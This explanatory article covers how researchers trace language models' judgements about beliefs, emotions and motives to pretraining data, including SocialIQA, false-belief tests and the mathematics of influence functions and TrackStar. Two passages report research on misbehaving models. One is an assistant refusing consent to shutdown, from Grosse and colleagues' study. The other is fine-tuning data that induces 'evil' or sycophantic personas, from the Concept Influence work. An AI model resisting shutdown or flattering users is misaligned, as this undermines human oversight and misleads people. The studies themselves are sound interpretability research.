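# Tracing a language model's judgements about beliefs, emotions and moral intentions to its training data

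## What it means to trace a model's judgements about people

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely answer questions about what people believe, feel and intend. The answers come from training on text, most of it from a very large body of documents called the pretraining corpus. Training-data attribution is any method that estimates how much particular training text contributed to a model's behaviour. Researchers have begun to use it on judgements about people, to find out which novels, forum threads or help pages contributed to an answer about someone's state of mind.

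### Two test questions

Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) published 37,588 three-choice questions about everyday situations in *SocialIQA*. In one of them, Tracy has accidentally pressed up against Austin in a small elevator, and it was awkward. The reader must choose whether Tracy did this to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator, or to get flirty with Austin. The right answer is to squeeze into the elevator. The story never mentions a crowd, so the reader has to infer one, knowing that people in a packed elevator put up with contact they would otherwise avoid. The reader also has to see that the word "accidentally" rules out the two answers in which Tracy wanted to be close to Austin.

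A false-belief task is a story test in which a character believes something the reader knows is false. Psychologists have given such stories to children since the 1980s. In a version written for computers, Noah and Nathan are in a garden with a banana in a basket. Nathan leaves, and Noah moves the banana to a suitcase. Asked where Nathan will look for it, a reader should answer the basket. To do so, the reader must notice that Nathan was away when the banana was moved and distinguish its real location from where he last saw it.

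A question about where the banana really is requires none of this, so researchers can use it for comparison. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, put both sorts of question to GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. It answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly, but only 55–60% of those about where a character thinks an object is. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Models have improved a lot since then, but the comparison still shows what the belief questions test beyond reading comprehension.

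### Beliefs, emotions and intentions

Both questions require mental-state attribution, which means judging what a person believes, feels, wants or intends. Theory of mind is the ability to make such attributions and use them to predict behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. For a language model, it is safest to use the term only for performance on tests.

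A belief depends on what the person has seen or heard, so a careful reader can work out Nathan's belief from who was in the garden at each point. An emotion depends on what the person wanted and how things turned out, and the reader has to attribute it to the right person. In another SocialIQA question, Aubrey, who is older and stronger, loses to Alex at arm wrestling. When asked how Alex would feel, BERT-large, a language model from 2018, chose "ashamed" instead of the correct answer, "boastful". "Ashamed" would be a fair guess about Aubrey.

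An intention is what a person was trying to bring about, and the act alone often doesn't show what it was. Intentions also matter for blame. If Tracy had pressed against Austin to flirt, Tracy would be to blame for the same contact. Whistleblowing is a harder case, because observers may think that someone who reports a colleague is doing their duty and still suspect them of disloyalty or spite. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) starts from this ambiguity and from psychological research in which people's judgement of an act depends on the motive they attribute to it.

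SocialIQA covers these states unevenly. Questions about what someone will want to do next make up 29% of it, feelings 21% and motives 12%, and none of its question types is about what a person believes. It tests social reasoning, meaning the ability to answer questions about people's motives, feelings and likely reactions in everyday situations. A model could do well on SocialIQA and badly on the banana story, or the reverse, and there is no reason to assume that the same training text helps with both.

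### From training text to an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its parameters, often many billions of numbers, fix those probabilities. During pretraining, a program runs the model over the corpus and adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next become more probable. The measure of error is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

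loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens).

The loss on the next token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The gradient for a text is the list of parameter changes, one entry per parameter, that would most increase the loss on that text. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, then moves on to the next batch of text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point during training.

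Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training the base model further on example requests with good responses, and usually also on comparisons between better and worse responses. The chatbots that most people use are instruction-tuned. Much of the research on tracing uses base models, in which fewer kinds of training affect the answer.

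Researchers can still test a base model with multiple-choice questions. Sap and colleagues gave GPT-3 the situation and the question, computed the probability it assigned to each answer as a continuation, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. The model's "judgement" that Tracy was squeezing into the elevator therefore means that it assigned those words a higher probability than either of the two alternatives.

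This makes it possible to ask precisely which training text made these answers more likely. Testing a single document would mean training a second model in the same way but without that document. If the second model gives the right answer a lower probability than the original does, the document supported that answer. Such support does not always change a test score, because a document may raise the probability of all three options without changing their order, or widen a lead that the right answer already had.

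Tracing a model's answer means finding where in the training data it came from, which is easy to confuse with asking whether the model really understands minds. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, a review of the field, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) attribute much of the disagreement about whether models understand minds to an ambiguity. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it gets from the story to the answer by the same computation. A document could have contributed to an answer under either standard, so a successful trace does not show which of them the model meets.

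The other question is which internal components compute the answer. The AI company Anthropic, introducing its work on influence functions (a family of attribution methods), contrasts two ways of studying a model. Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up, starting with individual units and small circuits inside the network, while a top-down approach starts from observable behaviour. Anthropic expects the two to meet eventually. For now they give different information. Researchers could map the whole circuit behind the banana answer without learning which documents influenced it, or list those documents without locating the circuit.

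### What a test score leaves open

Tracing explains a model's answer to a test question, so its value depends partly on what the test measures. SocialIQA scores partly reflect the wording of the answers. Sap and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking many of the wrong answers from people who had answered a different question about the same situation. But BERT-large, after training on the SocialIQA training set, still scored 45.5% on the development set when it saw only the three answers, where chance is 33.3%. When it also saw the situation and question, it scored 66%, compared with 87% for people.

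The dispute over false beliefs began when a language model did well on tests of them. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Hu and colleagues report that it solved 75%.

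Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to stories from an early version of that work. In one original story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, the best model in that early version, gave a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate, which is correct. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the probability of "chocolate" was still 95%. It was 98% when the bag was opaque but Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the misleading label. In a different story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and the model gave a 99% probability that Mark himself thinks the cat is in the basket. For one prompt, an accidental double space changed the model's top answer.

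Ullman argues that such failures should carry more weight than an average gives them. Suppose a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be over 99%, but the sensible conclusion is that it never learned to multiply. By the same reasoning, Ullman accepts the tests for children but doubts them for machines, because what we already know about how children think is part of the evidence.

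That seems right for GPT-3.5, but altered stories have their own problems. To pass the transparent-bag version, a model must also infer that a person looking at a transparent bag can see what is inside, so a model that fails may still be able to attribute beliefs. Hu and colleagues point to an experiment in which people did worse on altered items too, although models did even worse. They also describe ways a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. Or a company may train its model on the items that earlier versions failed, which raises the score without changing how the model reaches its answers. Hu and colleagues call this "training away", and to avoid it they suggest testing openly available models, whose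 parameters do not change after release.

Results from 2026 have not settled the argument. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude all had perfect scores on the simplest false-belief stories. The team also wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case the published ones had entered the training data, and the models passed most of those too. They did poorly on two kinds of change. When the moved object was in transparent containers, only GPT-5 scored at least half marks, and when it was on top of the containers, every model scored zero. In one such story, a flower moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. A summary of Claude's reasoning described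 this as a "classic false belief task" and wrongly concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of picturing a scene from words, and they interpret the overall improvement as the models becoming more robust at finding solutions they could already reach. Claude's remark also fits a less generous reading, that the model recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the familiar answer. The experiment had only a handful of items per change and no human scores on the new stories, so we cannot tell from it which reading is right.

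It is also unclear how much the extra reasoning helps. De Haan and colleagues found that Claude did better on the altered stories with reasoning switched on. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally do no better on theory-of-mind tests than their non-reasoning counterparts. It also reports that errors cluster in the longest responses and that limiting the length of reasoning improves performance. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and newer ones may well succeed on the stories that these got wrong.

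The more lasting problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second generation of theory-of-mind tests, developed in response to early criticism, with balanced question categories and items that were not in the pretraining corpus. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that claiming a model has theory of mind requires an explicit theory of how that ability relates to other abilities, and scores that fit the predicted pattern across many tests. A trace cannot supply such a theory, but it could add useful evidence, for instance by showing whether the text behind a correct false-belief answer consisted of psychology textbooks that retell the test or ordinary stories about people who were out of the room when something happened.

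### Similar verdicts, different motives

Scores can hide disagreement even when a model's verdict matches the human one. In September 2026 Wu and Dreher compared five language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b) with two existing samples of 125 and 742 people. The models and the people all judged the same case, in which a hospital physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer says nothing, tells the hospital's compliance department, tells the authorities or tells a national newspaper.

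Respondents rated Dr Bauer on sixteen character traits and twelve possible motives, using a scale from 1 to 6. The motives fell into four groups: duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), helping others, self-interest and hostility ("wanted to humiliate others"). For each human sample, each model answered each version 200 times, with instructions to reply as a person of a given age, gender and student status.

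The models' ratings of character were close to people's. Across the four versions, their average ratings correlated with those of the smaller human sample at 0.90 to 0.95, although a correlation over four averages is weak evidence. The table shows how much the average rating changed between silence and any kind of disclosure, for people in the smaller sample and for the models with the lowest and highest figures.

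| Rating | People | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 (Llama 3.1 8B) | +2.61 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 (Llama 3.1 8B) | +4.95 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +0.65 (Llama 3.1 8B) | +3.52 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 (gpt-oss-120b) | −0.31 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 (gpt-oss-120b) | +0.49 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

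People thought better of Dr Bauer for speaking up, which they attributed mainly to duty. They rated the wish to help others no higher for speaking up than for staying silent, whereas every model rated it higher. People also suspected more hostility in a whistleblower, especially one who went to the press. Their average hostility rating was 3.68 for the newspaper version and 2.06 for silence, compared with 1.76 and 1.61 from GPT-4o. Across all conditions, models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and hostility 1.07 points lower.

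Among people, a physician who seemed hostile got a lower character rating, even after Wu and Dreher controlled for the other motives and the version of the story. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. The comparison calls for caution because the models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the maximum to all three duty items, and so little spread can distort the result. The study was also not preregistered and used a single scenario. The gap in the wish to help is harder to explain away, since it has the same sign in all five models and is larger than half a point in each.

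It is unknown why the models judge whistleblowers more kindly. Wu and Dreher mention four possible causes that their data cannot separate: the training data, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, how the models interpret the prompt, and how they use the scale. A trace could test whether the training data is a cause, but not for these five models, because their developers have not published that data.

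### Models with a public corpus

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are closed, so outsiders can send them questions but cannot inspect their parameters. The other three models in the whistleblower study are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the final parameters. Outsiders can use these to compute a gradient for any text, but they cannot trace a judgement to its training data because only the developer can tell whether the model trained on that text. A fully open model also comes with its training data.

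OLMo 3 is a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the release as the entire "model flow", meaning the data and code for every stage of training and the intermediate checkpoints. The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The team turned each base model into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first. Other developers have also released fully open models, including Marin, Apertus and K2-V2.

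Dolma 3 is OLMo 3's pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues published both a pool of about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and the mix of about 6 trillion on which the model trained. The mix is the relevant one for tracing because it can repeat some documents and leave out others. The base model then went through two shorter stages. One used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The other trained the model on long documents. A search confined to the pretraining mix will therefore miss whatever the base model learned about people in these later stages.

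Because of this openness, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter base model in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, the most detailed attempt so far to trace social reasoning to its sources. But OLMo 3 7B is much smaller than the leading commercial models, and a trace of its answers is direct evidence only about that model.

Answering the question takes a lot of computation even when the corpus is public. Dolma 3 contains about 1.26 billion documents, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). Base training of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Even with the smaller model, researchers can't retrain once for every document they leave out, so they have to estimate what the retrained model would have done.

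## How influence functions estimate the effect of a training document

The ideal experiment is to train a second model without one document, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. This is expensive, and even one run would be hard to interpret, because a network's final parameters also depend on its random starting values, which matter far more than one document in a billion.

Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how the model would differ if a document were deleted from its training data. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects a fit, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning. The method calculates how the trained model would shift if the document's weight in training changed by a tiny amount, then extrapolates to deletion.

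### Deriving the score

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the n documents in the training data and θ the list of the model's parameters. L(z, θ) is the loss on document z for a model with parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

R(θ) = (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

These parameters are written θ̂. If one document z has a small extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and the best parameters shift slightly to θ̂(ε). Setting ε to 1/n would count the document twice, and setting it to −1/n would cancel the document's share of the average, which amounts to deleting it.

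At a minimum the gradient, written ∇, is zero, so

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This stays true as ε changes, so we can differentiate it with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the result is

H × dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0.

Here dθ̂/dε is the rate at which the best parameters move as the document gains weight. H is the Hessian of the average loss, a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter. It describes curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. Solving for the movement gives

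dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The minus sign means that extra weight on the document moves the parameters against its gradient, towards a lower loss on that document. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ determines how far they move. They move much less in directions of high curvature, where a small movement sharply raises the loss on the rest of the training data, than in directions of low curvature. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training examples.

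The remaining step is from the parameters to an answer. Let q be a test question together with its right answer, and L(q, θ) the loss on that answer. By the chain rule, L(q, θ̂) changes at the rate −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) as z gains weight, where ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A document that supports the answer makes this loss fall. Flipping the sign makes support positive:

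influence score of z on q = ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that removing a document with a positive score should make the model less confident in its answer, while removing one with a negative score should make it more confident. Dividing the score by n gives the estimated rise in the loss on q when the document is removed.

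Without H⁻¹, the score would only measure whether two gradients point the same way. Koh and Liang tested the effect of this curvature term on a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the model recognise a particular test 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. With H⁻¹ included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. Similarly, a story about someone's beliefs does not necessarily help a model answer a question about beliefs correctly, even though they share a subject.

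### A worked example

Suppose the model is a single number θ and the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is the mean, 3. We want to know what θ would be without the 6.

The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, which is 3 − 6 = −3 for the 6. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1, and the formula gives dθ̂/dε = −1 × (−3) = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/3, so the estimated shift is 3 × (−1/3) = −1 and the estimated new θ is 2. The exact new θ is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5, so the formula underestimates the size of the shift.

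The estimate falls short because H describes the curvature with the 6 still in the data. Removing the 6 also removes its third of the curvature, leaving 2/3. Dividing by this smaller curvature gives the larger, actual change in θ, −1 ÷ (2/3) = −1.5. Koh and Liang drop the term for this change in curvature from their derivation because it is negligible when ε is close to zero. In this example, the exact solution is θ̂(ε) = 3 + 3ε/(1 + ε), and the influence function approximates it with the straight line 3 + 3ε.

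Removing one of n numbers shifts their mean by n/(n − 1) times the influence function's estimate. This ratio is 1.5 for three numbers and almost exactly 1 for a billion. Even with a large dataset, the estimate is too small when a researcher removes many examples together. Removing a fraction p of the data shifts the mean by 1/(1 − p) times the estimate, or twice the estimate when half the data is removed.

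We can also score the three examples against a test question, a new observation of 2, for which the model's prediction of 3 is slightly too high. The test gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, so the influence scores equal the training gradients, which are 2, 1 and −3. The examples 1 and 2 support a good prediction, and the example 6 opposes it. The scores always add up to zero at an optimum, because the gradients of all the training examples cancel there. Even ideal training data would therefore produce some negative scores, so a negative score doesn't mean that something is wrong with a document.

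The size of a score is less reliable than its sign. Taken literally, the score of −3 means that removing the 6 would lower the loss on the test question by 1, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5. The loss actually falls to 0.125.

### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also assumes that training has reached that point and that the change in weight is small. The mean of three numbers meets the first two conditions, and the error came only from removing a third of the data, which is not a small change.

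A neural network's loss is not convex, and many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, so there is no single optimum to follow as ε changes. The curvature is zero in some directions, so H has no inverse, and negative in others, where the formula can move the parameters the wrong way. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches any minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the original formula is undefined under these conditions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that it performs poorly in practice.

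Removing a single document from a large corpus easily counts as the small change that influence functions assume, but removing a large group may not. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn that the estimate can be inaccurate for groups. They propose a second-order version that keeps some of the terms the original drops, and it matched the true effect more closely for linear models. The sum of the scores for a category of text therefore need not equal the effect of deleting that category.

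Koh and Liang addressed the problem with convexity by adding a damping term, a small positive number λ, to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. They tested this on an image classifier that had 2,616 parameters and had not finished training. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, but they computed the actual changes by continuing to train from the existing parameters rather than retraining from scratch. Other researchers later compared influence scores with retraining in larger networks and found such poor agreement that they called the scores "fragile".

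### What the scores measure instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, proposed a different explanation, that the scores are accurate answers to a question other than the one about retraining. They split the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Two are genuine errors, one from the straight-line extrapolation and one from inverting the Hessian only approximately. The other three are differences in what the two procedures measure:

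- Retraining starts from random parameters, while an influence function describes changes near the parameters the model already has.
- Damping penalises movement away from those parameters, which ordinary retraining does not.
- Further training of an unfinished model changes it in ways that have nothing to do with the removed example.

In the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch, and the two errors were usually at least ten times smaller.

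They then defined a quantity that the scores do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped and f(θ, x) the model's output for input x. The response function gives the parameters that minimise

(1/n) × Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. With the losses that language models use, including D is equivalent to training the model on its own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. The middle term changes the weight of document z, as before, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their original values. When ε is zero, θₛ is the best solution, even if the original training was unfinished.

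Differentiating this objective gives the earlier formula with G + λI in place of H. G, called the Gauss–Newton Hessian, is the average of JᵀHᵧJ over the training data, where J describes how the outputs change with the parameters and Hᵧ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. G never has negative curvature, and λI adds a little positive curvature in every direction, so G + λI always has an inverse. *Steering by Influence* emphasises that the resulting score is the exact rate of change of the response function, although researchers often introduce G + λI as a substitute for the true Hessian.

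Bae and colleagues removed twenty images, one at a time, from the training data of each of several networks that recognise handwritten digits. The table shows how well the predicted changes in test loss correlated with the results of three procedures.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
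| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The comparison used only twenty removals, and the rank correlations with the response function were lower for some networks (0.52 for LeNet). Still, the difference between the last column and the other two is large. For logistic regression, where the loss is convex and training had converged, the scores also matched retraining.

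A high score means that if someone pushed the finished model to fit the document less well, while holding its other predictions steady, the right answer would become less probable. This is a narrower claim than "the model learned this from that document". Bae and colleagues argue that it is enough for many practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that seems right. It is less clearly enough for finding where an ability came from. Suppose that children's stories taught a model early in training to separate what a character believes from what is true, and that many other kinds of text later maintained the ability. A small push away from the stories at the end of training might then change very little, so the stories would get low scores even though they taught the skill.

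### From small models to language models

Influence functions worked well in some of Koh and Liang's own demonstrations, where the conditions suited the method. In one, they trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. They had removed most of the young children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such error, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

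The same calculation needs far more computing power for a language model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang had already found a way to avoid building the full Hessian. They first approximated H⁻¹∇L(q), which depends only on the question, using repeated products of the Hessian with a list of numbers. They then multiplied the result by the gradient of each training example. But for a large model, the approximation can take thousands of steps, each requiring as much computation as a gradient.

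*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest earlier application had 300 million. The researchers used the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian and approximated it with EK-FAC, which ignores curvature linking different layers. Within each layer, EK-FAC builds an approximation from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction. The researchers fitted this approximation once per model and reused it for every question.

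The training documents then required the most computation. Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the team searched only part of it. In some searches, they first selected the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question. This filter takes little computation, but it can miss passages that are related in meaning but not in wording. In other searches, they used an unfiltered sample and processed dozens of questions at once, so they could reuse each training gradient for all of them.

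One of Grosse and colleagues' test cases was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to keep existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the twenty most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the conversation, but few were related to its subject. One was about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer called Hal asks the crew to stay. Another influential passage was about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues also found more abstract connections in the larger model for mathematics, programming and role-play, and across languages.

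If the trend also holds for judgements about people, the size of the model will affect which documents a trace identifies as influential. For a small model's answer about Nathan and the banana, these might be mainly texts about baskets and suitcases, while for a larger model's answer they might be stories about people who missed an important event. OLMo 3 7B is between the two model sizes in the shutdown example, so we can't assume that its most influential documents will be as abstract as those of the largest model.

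They also found that a passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence to almost nothing. Low scores can therefore be misleading. SocialIQA usually describes an event and then asks about a feeling or motive, so a novel that says "Alex was boastful that evening" and only afterwards mentions the arm-wrestling match might get a low score, although a human reader could learn the same connection from it.

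Grosse and colleagues list several limits. They used only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers and studied only pretraining. They tested their approximation against the response function, not against the effects of real training. They also expect the method to miss large reorganisations of the network during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

### TrackStar and Bergson

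Even with EK-FAC, a researcher who thinks of a new question has to compute the training gradients again. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided this by compressing each gradient and storing it. Their method, TrackStar, processes documents and questions in the same way:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, adding up the contributions of all the tokens in the document. For a question, count only the tokens of the answer.
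2. Divide each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, written √V. The optimiser, the program that updates the parameters during training, already keeps an estimate of V. This prevents a few unusually active parameters from dominating the result.
3. Apply a random projection P, which compresses the billions of entries into 65,536 numbers. Each of these is a randomly weighted sum of the original entries. Random sums roughly preserve how well two gradients line up, so it is still possible to compare them.
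4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), a step called preconditioning. R is a table of how strongly the compressed entries vary together across many examples, and it takes the place of the Hessian. Multiplying both gradients by R^(−1/2) has the same effect as putting R⁻¹ between them, where the original formula has H⁻¹.
5. Divide by the length of the resulting list of numbers, so that every document and every question has length 1. This is unit normalisation.
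6. Take the dot product of the document's list and the question's list. The score is between −1 and 1.

Chang and colleagues applied this to a model with 8 billion parameters and to all 365 million passages of C4, a corpus of web text they had trained it on. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. The researchers asked the model 5,415 factual questions, such as which country a college is in, and compared TrackStar with simplified versions of itself and with BM25, a standard search method that matches words. To measure influence, they trained the model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately and recorded the average rise in the probability of the right answer.

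| Method | Average rise in the answer's probability | Questions with a passage stating the fact in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 2.11% | 51.5% |
| Without preconditioning by R | 1.95% | 39.3% |
| Without R or unit normalisation | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| BM25 | 0.83% | 84.5% |

Unit normalisation makes by far the biggest difference. Long passages tend to have large gradients, so without normalisation they rank highest whether or not they are relevant. Once every document's gradient has the same length, the score is closer to a measure of how specifically the document affects this question compared with everything else the model does. It no longer estimates how much the loss would rise if the document were removed from the training data.

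The comparison with BM25 shows that the passages that most affect an answer are often not the ones that state it. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and Chang and colleagues think it may be guessing from the name in such cases. A few results looked like noise, such as a podcast about comics ranking first for a question about Cadillac. The team also suspects that the model learns very common facts early in training, after which passages stating them produce only small gradients.

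The corpus usually has no sentence that states the answer to a social reasoning question. For example, no document gives the reason Tracy pressed against Austin. This makes it harder to tell a surprising but real influence from noise.

Bergson is an open-source library that implements TrackStar. Matlin and colleagues used it to score OLMo 3's training documents against SocialIQA and three other tests. They compressed the gradient of each weight matrix into 256 numbers (16 × 16) and based the preconditioner on 100,000 random training documents together with the test questions. To reduce computation, they averaged the gradients of each test's questions before comparing them with the documents' gradients. They also averaged the scores within each category of text, because they considered the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret.

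The formula takes both gradients with respect to the same parameters, but Matlin and colleagues computed the documents' gradients on the base model and the questions' gradients on OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which follows multiple-choice instructions more reliably. Like Laura Ruis and colleagues, who used the same arrangement, they ignored the extra curvature that instruction tuning might add. They also ran a version with both gradients from the base model as a check, but their published results come from the mixed version. Those results therefore relate pretraining documents to a later model's answers, on the assumption that instruction tuning did not change the relevant gradients too much.

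TrackStar's preconditioner is designed to reduce the influence of whatever the questions in a test have in common, which may cause a problem for judgements about people. With factual questions, this removes the effect of a shared template, such as "is located in the following country", and leaves the individual facts. But the questions in a false-belief test also all require the reader to keep track of what a character knows, and preconditioning could weaken that signal along with the template. A researcher could check this by running the same test with and without the questions' contribution to R.

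### Choosing what to trace

Every score depends on the query, the quantity whose gradient the researcher compares with the documents' gradients. Most studies use the loss on the right answer. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a chosen completion, which is the loss on that completion with the sign reversed, and Matlin and colleagues used the loss on each test question's correct answer. These queries tie the trace to the model's observable behaviour.

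The drawback is that a document counts as support if it makes the answer's words more likely for any reason. In the banana story, a document could raise the probability of "basket" because it is about someone with a mistaken belief, or because it is about picnics. Of the top passages that Chang and colleagues found in C4, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name, which could have made that name more likely whatever the question was.

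Comparing answers or questions can remove some of this. The formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, so the query could be the log-probability of "basket" minus that of "suitcase". A document that makes both words more likely would then get a low score. A researcher could also subtract a document's score on the question of where the banana really is from its score on the question of where Nathan will look. The difference would be closer to the document's effect on belief attribution in particular. However, subtracting two noisy scores gives a noisier one. When Chang and colleagues replaced the loss with a margin between the right completion and the alternatives, factual tracing got worse.

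*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) bases the query on a concept instead of the answer's words. When a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to a concept, for example by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept. If v is that direction and a(x) the activations for a text x, the strength of the concept is the dot product v · a(x). The method replaces the gradient of the loss with the gradient of this strength and leaves the rest of the influence formula unchanged.

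Concept Influence was tested on data that makes models misbehave. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained faults such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Different methods then ranked the examples by how much they contributed to an "evil" or sycophantic character, and the models were trained again without the top-ranked examples. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

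Asked about revenge, a model recommended violence and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions identified training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants as influential, while Concept Influence identified data about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

The method took about twenty minutes for 1,000 examples, as long as ordinary influence functions. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, took less than a minute. The simpler version sometimes failed completely when the training data was very different from the behaviour, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems. But it did best on a set of ordinary conversations, where training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest produced a model that followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set and behaved less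 harmfully.

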